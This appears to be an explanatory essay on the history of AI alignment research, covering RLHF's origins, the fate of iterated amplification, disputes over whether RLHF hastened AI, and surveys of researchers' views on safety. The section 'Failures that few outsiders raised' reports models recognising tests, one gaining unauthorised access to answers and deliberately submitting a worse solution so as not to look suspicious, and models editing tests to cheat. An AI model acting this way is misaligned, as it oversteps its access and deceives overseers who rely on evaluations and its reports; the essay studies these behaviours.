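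He had planned to move on to language models quickly. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype with an older kind of neural network, but it wasn't promising enough to continue. Irving assembled a larger team in 2018, and its first results, in 2019, were text continuations with a happy tone and summaries that copied from the source. After the 2020 paper on summaries, the method seemed ready for products. A group under Ryan Lowe took it into production, which led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and then to ChatGPT in November 2022.

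The objection that dangerous AI was too remote to study was borne out least. In 2015, Andrew Ng said he did not know how to work on the problem. Seven years later, a method that researchers had developed partly with that problem in mind reached the public. By October 2026, Li and colleagues were describing AI systems that write software on their own and do new mathematical research. Narrower failures, in which a system maximizes its score instead of doing what its designers intended, now occur in products that hundreds of millions of people use, though none of this proves that AI will cause a catastrophe.

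### What became of amplification?

Preference learning became a standard part of training, but iterated amplification in its original form did not. In 2023 Christiano admitted that he had expected debate and splitting tasks to give interesting results with Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. He had underestimated the necessary model size by a factor of about a hundred. He called this "the big miscalculation", because researchers could have spent those years on approaches that suited smaller models.

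Researchers continued to pursue several of the ideas separately. OpenAI researchers worked on tasks in which people needed AI help with the parts, such as summarising a book from summaries of its sections. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people consult an unreliable chatbot while answering difficult questions. People with the chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without help. This resembles the assistance DeepMind had proposed in recursive reward modelling, except that the chatbot helped people answer questions rather than judge another system's work.

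According to Li and colleagues, at least one large project to train mathematical models had one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism. This is a closer descendant, with much the same structure as Leike's 2018 example of an agent that criticises another's plan.

Whether this counts as amplification depends on the definition, which Leike had found hard to state precisely. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes described the original scheme as repeated rounds in which a model learns to imitate a team that uses the previous model. None of the later projects described here did that over many rounds on real questions. The objection that people might not be able to split such questions therefore remains untested, apart from the trouble with obfuscated arguments.

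### Did work on human feedback speed up AI?

Christiano published his defence of training with human feedback on 25 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. Critics argued that the method had made AI more useful and profitable, and so had hastened the dangers it was supposed to prevent. He answered that researchers can't productively study harder alignment problems until somebody has built the basic solution, which debate and recursive reward modelling also depend on. He also thought that other laboratories would have developed the method once it mattered commercially, and that if nobody had, people would have underestimated AI for longer and spending would have jumped more suddenly later.

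A commenter, evidently the "Oliver" Christiano mentions in a footnote, found this baffling. The commenter wrote that human feedback was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. They put the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment.

Christiano gave more credit to the free chat window and to people not knowing how good language models already were. He thought that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning. Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison, since the company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, but another commenter found the newer generation much better at dialogue. OpenAI may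 have changed other things as well, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, came up in the argument a few weeks later, after it had behaved erratically in public. The critic cited Gwern's guess that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback, and called the result "economically unviable". Someone replied that Microsoft had probably just used poor training data, because older models trained without such feedback didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did.

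Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. Once the critic explained that the $10 billion was part of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, Christiano said he would probably agree. He estimated that cancelling the ChatGPT release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks. In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up the arrival of such systems by a few days. All these figures are guesses, because there is no way to test what would have happened without ChatGPT's release in 2022.

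The general objection, that safety research would help to build a commercial product, proved correct. The specific objection about human feedback came slightly too late to count as prescient, because the critic dated that argument to the two years before the post. Hoffman warned about a race early enough, in 2017, but he considered that scenario the less likely one. His other worry was about mistaking an easier problem for the harder one. Christiano partly conceded this in 2023, when he wrote that progress on human feedback should not automatically count as progress on alignment.

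### Failures that few outsiders raised

Critics outside the field seldom asked what would happen if a model recognised that it was being tested. Højmark and colleagues found models recognising this in their own experiments. One chose the users' preference over the grader's because it had concluded that the real graders would reward that choice. They also cite Anthropic's account of its Claude Mythos model, which gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". As early as 2019, specialists had described a model that behaves well only during training and testing, but the press and the general forums almost never mentioned the possibility.

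Outsiders also treated reward hacking as an accident confined to a single task, like the CoastRunners boat going in circles. Li and colleagues describe a more troubling pattern in which some language models learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests, then behaved dishonestly in situations unrelated to programming.

In 2025, OpenAI was surprised by how its customers used ChatGPT. It wrote that people had started to ask for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Hardly anyone in the discussions of 2016 to 2020 had imagined people asking an AI whether they were right about a private worry. The people whom they thought an AI might mislead were nearly always paid labellers, judges or voters.

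### Too early to judge

Iyad Rahwan's 2018 warning about circular arguments is hard to test on questions with a definite answer, which nearly all the debate experiments used. Sandra Wachter, who studies law and ethics at Oxford, told Quanta Magazine that results from fields like mathematics may not apply where the truth is "very gray". In 2026, Kenton's team agreed that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery when no correct answer exists.

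Zvi Mowshowitz doubted in 2017 that human feedback could contain a sufficiently strong learner. The systems studied so far offer only indirect evidence. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update in about 24 hours, so that model was flawed but not out of control. o3 is more concerning because it focused more on the grader as training went on, and a stronger system might do this in ways that are harder to detect.

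The dispute over an intelligence explosion also remains open. AI systems now do some of the programming and mathematics that such a process would need, but people still take part in building each new model. François Chollet's claim about bottlenecks is about what happens when people are no longer needed for that work, so it has not yet been tested.

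## Did framing change the field's credibility among engineers?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Google announced in June 2016, used a clumsy cleaning robot as its example instead of a superintelligence, and many reporters and developers welcomed the change. It is harder to establish whether this framing also raised the standing of alignment research among engineers, since most of them never posted a comment about it. Evidence of their opinion has to come from measures such as survey answers, papers accepted at major conferences, citations, the number of newcomers to the field and use of its methods.

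Several of these measures are ambiguous. Conference reviewers accepted the preference-learning paper in 2017 after arguing about its novelty, which shows that they thought it was sound machine learning but not that they shared the concern behind it. An engineer who wants a more polite chatbot may cite the same paper as a colleague who fears losing control of AI. Companies adopted the method because it improved their products, and people may enter a field because it pays well.

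Leading computer scientists now support the field openly. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell sat on the steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and dozens of researchers from universities and AI companies contributed. But the contributors had all taken part in a conference on AI safety, so surveys that include people with no connection to the field are a better guide to what ordinary engineers think.

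### Seven years of surveys

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The last answers arrived on 28 June 2016, about a week after Google published *Concrete Problems*. The survey therefore measured opinion before that paper could have had much effect, although the survey period overlapped with the kill-switch headlines.

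Respondents said how much more or less society should prioritise AI safety research than it did at the time. The questionnaire defined this as research aimed mainly at minimising AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities. One of its four examples was research on long-term existential risks (risks to humanity's survival).

Other researchers later asked versions of the same question. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues did so in 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The research group AI Impacts repeated the original survey, with almost identical questions, in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of a larger version from 2023.

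| When | Who answered | Wanted safety research to have more priority |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences, 21% of those contacted | 47% |
| September–October 2019 | 524 authors from the same two conferences, 17% of those contacted | 68% |
| June–August 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals, 15% of those contacted; 1,329 got this question | 70% |

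The question was whether safety research should have more priority than it had at the time, so the meaning of "more" depended on the year. Society took the subject more seriously in 2023 than in 2016, so a researcher who answered "more" in 2023 wanted a higher absolute level of priority than one who gave the same answer in 2016.

The survey question changed between 2016 and 2019, which makes it hard to tell whether the concrete framing caused the jump. After consulting safety researchers, Zhang and colleagues described the field as work on AI systems that fail less easily, deserve more trust and do what their operator intends. Their examples included coping with distributional shift, one of Google's five problems, and they dropped the example about existential risk. They warned that the new definition might explain the higher figure. Because the 2019 question itself used the concrete framing,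 the survey could not show whether researchers had changed their minds or were approving of something different.

The 2022 survey used nearly the original wording, including the original kind of definition, and support was about the same as in 2019. Support had therefore really risen by 2022, even if wording accounts for some of the jump in 2019.

A small experiment in the 2023 survey gave some respondents the old definition and others a version with an added example about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The answers hardly differed (p = 0.564). This is only weak evidence about framing in general, because both versions mentioned existential risk. Nobody tested the original definition against the one from 2019.

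### The concern itself

Another set of questions is more relevant to alignment. In 2016 and 2023, respondents considered an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In December 2016, after the first survey had closed, OpenAI described a small, real case of this when it wrote about the CoastRunners boat.

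In 2016, 39 percent of respondents thought Russell's argument pointed to an important problem or one of the most important in the field. In 2023, 54 percent chose one of the top two answers, although the 2023 report labels the lower of the two "very important" instead of "important". The share who considered the problem harder than other problems in AI rose from 33 to 57 percent.

The questions on Russell's argument are more informative about framing than the question on priorities, because his argument concerns highly advanced AI and doesn't mention cleaning robots. More researchers came to accept the original concern, not just a modest version of it.

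Researchers were slower to accept that anyone should work on Russell's problem right away. In 2016, 63 percent of respondents said working on it was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only 8 percent said it was more valuable. Respondents in 2023 still did not generally consider it more valuable than other work. Among researchers, Andrew Ng's view that nobody could yet do productive work on the danger seems to have outlasted the view that there was no danger.

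Accepting the argument also did not make researchers sympathetic to public alarm. Of the 671 researchers the 2023 team asked, 55 percent said people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research.

Surveys of neighbouring groups show a similar split. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports that 58 percent of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, should be an important concern for their field. Only 36 percent found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of all-out nuclear war.

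In 2019 the machine-learning researchers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues also rated how important it was to manage various problems over the next ten years. They rated making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" as less important than the American public did, and preventing critical failures (the questionnaire's examples included a power cut lasting several days) as slightly more important. These ratings are consistent with engineers responding better to specific accidents than to talk of values, but the two items also describe different dangers, and the researchers rated nearly all the problems as fairly important.

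### Three percent or seventy?

A University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict all this. In mid-2024, the team asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 3 percent mentioned existential risk and 4 percent mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

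Both results can be true, because a researcher can want much more safety research and still worry most about fake news. The ranking of worries also depends on how the team grouped the answers. It used about 50 groups, with separate ones for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, general fears about safety, and human disempowerment. Together these five make up as much as 12 percent, slightly more than any single group. But combining related groups would enlarge other worries too. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Ananya Karanam notes that nearly a quarter of answers concerned some kind of misuse or careless use.

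Eight years after the kill-switch headlines, one researcher still used HAL and the *Terminator* films' Skynet as examples of a worry they did not share: "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". Another 5 percent of answers named hype as the main problem.

The two survey teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the probability of human extinction treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from backers of campaigns about existential risk, which might have influenced its questions. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that its invitations did not mention risk. It adds that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction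 or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5 percent.

AI Impacts put the London survey's response rate at 4 percent, while the London team reported 7.6 percent. The figures differ because the London team counted all 7,595 people who started the survey, out of 99,516 invited, while AI Impacts counted only the 4,260 sets of answers that the team analysed (4.3 percent).

The criticism of probabilities has some merit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* itself cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. A forum post, *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, goes further, arguing that most machine-learning researchers have no belief about AI catastrophe that a probability would describe. People can answer questions about priority and importance with an ordinary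 opinion, so those questions are a safer measure of credibility.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in the latest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35 percent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The 2023 question did not offer stopping as an answer, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but the difference is large.

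### Engineers' own accounts

Surveys show what researchers thought but not what changed their minds. A few people wrote about the reasons at the time. One of them had attended a safety conference that the White House and Carnegie Mellon University held on 27 and 28 June 2016, a few days after Google published its list of five AI safety problems.

In *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, an attendee reports that the audience reacted with amusement when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft brought up superintelligence. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute then spoke about reward hacking, loss of control and the difficulty of specifying values. The attendee sensed that some listeners had assigned Mallah to a "superintelligence out-group", and nobody asked about his talk during the panel that followed.

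Dario Amodei discussed reward hacking and badly chosen objectives at the same conference. He described the long-term concerns as "extreme versions of accident risk", said it was too early to work on them directly, and recommended starting with existing systems. The attendee concluded that Google's paper was "essentially similar to a lot of work by MIRI" but used different language and was more widely received by mainstream researchers.

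The two speakers presented overlapping problems to the same audience, which is the closest the evidence comes to a direct comparison. But Mallah represented a campaign group and Amodei worked for Google, so listeners may have been responding to the employer as much as to the language. The attendee also cared about long-term risk and may have been quick to notice slights. A later speaker referred back to one of Mallah's points, so the audience had not completely ignored him.

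The attendee suspected that alarming press coverage had made researchers less willing to take the subject seriously. None of those present seemed to know the technical arguments, and the attendee guessed that most had read about the idea only in bad articles quoting Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. This explanation is plausible, but the attendee had talked with only about a dozen people from outside the field.

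A 2018 blog post, *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, explained the resistance more fully. It argued that machine-learning researchers see themselves as scientists and are likely to scoff at philosophers who tell them their science is dangerous. It added that a discussion of superintelligence that mentioned *The Terminator* had "already lost me". The post proposed basing safety work on "concrete problems and methods that can be developed and tested now", such as Google's five problems, preference learning and debate.

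The post responded to the *New York Times* article on Musk and Zuckerberg, and quoted Oren Etzioni's remark in it that among AI scientists, worrying about superintelligence now was "very much a fringe argument". Two years earlier, he had praised *Concrete Problems* for asking the right questions. The concrete framing had won his respect for the research but had not changed his opinion of the larger fear about superintelligence, as critics of that framing might have predicted.

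The blogger who first skipped the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues was put off by the human labour involved, not by any association with science fiction. This engineer changed their mind after reading more about how goals go wrong. The argument about alignment made the engineering seem worthwhile, the reverse of the usual hope that good engineering would lend the argument respectability.

The blogger still thought a thousand human judgements per task was a lot, and suggested giving the system prior knowledge before the feedback began. OpenAI had already done this by applying preference learning to language models that could write. Answering this complaint required a better method, which a change in presentation could not provide.

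### Unconvinced insiders

Some people inside the field also found the traditional arguments weak. In 2019 AI Impacts talked to four researchers who expected AI safety to turn out reasonably well without special efforts. One of them, Rohin Shah, summarised the conversations in his newsletter. AI Impacts chose the four for their optimism, so they do not represent the field, but their reasons are relevant to what engineers could be expected to accept.

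Paul Christiano said that people didn't care much about AI risk because the case for it was not yet very compelling, and that better arguments would make them take it more seriously. He expected evidence from more powerful systems to be the main thing that could change his own mind. Shah thought that problems would show up in advance and that machine-learning researchers would fix them, because nobody wants to build an AI that doesn't do what they intend.

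Adam Gleave also doubted the traditional arguments. He gave about a 10 percent chance that alignment was as hard as MIRI was often taken to believe, meaning that any design not based on mathematical principles would be unsafe. He instead justified safety work by arguing that some organisations were trying hard to build very powerful AI, while the field was not concentrating on the science and engineering needed to make it safe and reliable.

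The economist Robin Hanson said that AI safety had thousands of "fans" who confidently predicted doom, whatever the researchers themselves believed. He worried that when doom failed to arrive, people would learn to ignore the subject. Surveys showed no sign of this by 2023, since support for safety research had risen, but it could still happen if many more years pass without a disaster.

One commenter on Shah's summary doubted that machine-learning researchers would solve the underlying problem, describing a culture of trying random fixes until something appears to work. If that description is right, engineers could fully accept alignment as a research topic and still settle for patches that fail on stronger systems.

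### Disguise or translation?

If Google's paper contained much the same ideas as MIRI's work, a critic could say that its language hid the concern that motivated it. The attendee's notes from the 2016 conference offer some support for this suspicion. The attendee came away believing that research programmes could be relevant to long-term safety but also practical and "likely to be funded by skeptical policymakers". The attendee also advised the community to dress well, learn to compromise, and show that it opposed bad press about AI as strongly as anyone.

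By contrast, social scientists such as O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the science of AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate ones that fall unequally on different people. Someone who agrees with them may think the example of a cleaning robot makes the same priorities look respectable. Critics within the alignment community had the opposite fear. In 2017, Ben Hoffman warned against solving an easier problem and calling it the harder one.

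The charge of concealment is weak against the researchers themselves. Amodei told both his conference audience and an interviewer how the small failures related to the large ones, and Christiano and colleagues cited *Superintelligence* in their introduction. For Gleave, the practical case for safety work was the real reason to do it. But readers who knew only Google's announcement or the trade press could easily have missed the connection between small and large failures, because the announcement set the new work apart from speculation and reporters emphasised the contrast.

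The better reply is that the translation made part of the concern testable. Nobody can check whether a superintelligence would misread its instructions, but OpenAI found that labellers would reward a robot for only appearing to hold an object. A sceptic can repeat an experiment like that without accepting anything about the distant future. But such experiments favour failures that already occur in existing systems, so what a much more capable system would do gets less attention.

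Christiano's later statements also make deliberate disguise unlikely. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, which he considered fairly optimistic. In September 2026 he said he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He had discussed the danger publicly all along, and his estimate of it had grown as AI improved.

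### What else changed after 2016?

Framing was only one of several things that changed between the first survey and the later ones. AI became far more capable, donors and companies spent more on safety, famous laboratories began working on it, and preference learning became part of a very successful product. The evidence can rule out some but not all of these as the main cause of the rise in support.

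Commercial success came too late to affect the 2022 survey, which ended in August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Support for giving safety more attention barely rose between that survey and the next. OpenAI had already used preference learning in InstructGPT, but few people outside the industry had heard of it. ChatGPT may have changed how many people worked on human feedback without much affecting how many researchers thought safety deserved more attention.

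Money probably had little direct effect on the survey result, though it must have increased the number of people in the field. AI Impacts reports that about 10 percent of respondents in 2023 had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, a group that should include nearly everyone working on existential risk. Even if that whole group asked for more safety research, about two-thirds of the other respondents must have asked for it too for the total to reach 70 percent. Money could still have influenced those people indirectly, by paying for papers and talks that convinced them.

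The laboratories' prestige is much harder to separate from framing, because the plainly worded work came from well-known laboratories. Google published the five problems, and OpenAI and DeepMind published the preference-learning paper. A fair test would need equally plain language from an obscure group, or alarming language from a famous laboratory.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 comes close to the second case. Zhang and colleagues ran their survey in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model and critics were accusing it of seeking publicity. Respondents still trusted OpenAI to act in the public interest more than they trusted most of the other technology companies listed. Fifty-nine percent agreed that research institutions should discuss the possible harms of risky work before publishing it, and only 22 percent thought researchers must share a trained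 model every time.

OpenAI's angriest critics were therefore probably not typical of researchers at the main conferences, and alarming publicity had not ruined the company's reputation among those researchers. But there is no comparable survey from before the announcement, so their trust in OpenAI may have been higher then.

New researchers could also have changed the averages even if nobody changed their mind. Machine learning grew quickly, and someone who started a doctorate in 2019 may never have known a time when safety was a fringe subject. Asking the same people twice would settle this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that recontacted the 2016 respondents, but it compares their forecasts of AI progress, not their opinions of safety research.

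The remaining explanations are framing and growing capabilities, whose effects are difficult to separate before 2022 because GPT-2 and its successors gave researchers new reasons to worry in the same years that alignment papers introduced a new vocabulary. Personal accounts suggest that the vocabulary mattered most at the start, by persuading engineers like the 2018 blogger that there was something they could work on. The surveys cannot confirm this because they measure how much researchers value safety work, not what convinced them.

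The effects of framing and AI progress are easier to separate after 2023, because the public language became more alarming again while AI continued to improve. More than half of those questioned in the latest survey wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work, in the same autumn that Christiano warned of a near-term loss of control. If engineers had supported safety only when researchers presented it modestly, open talk of extinction should have driven them away.
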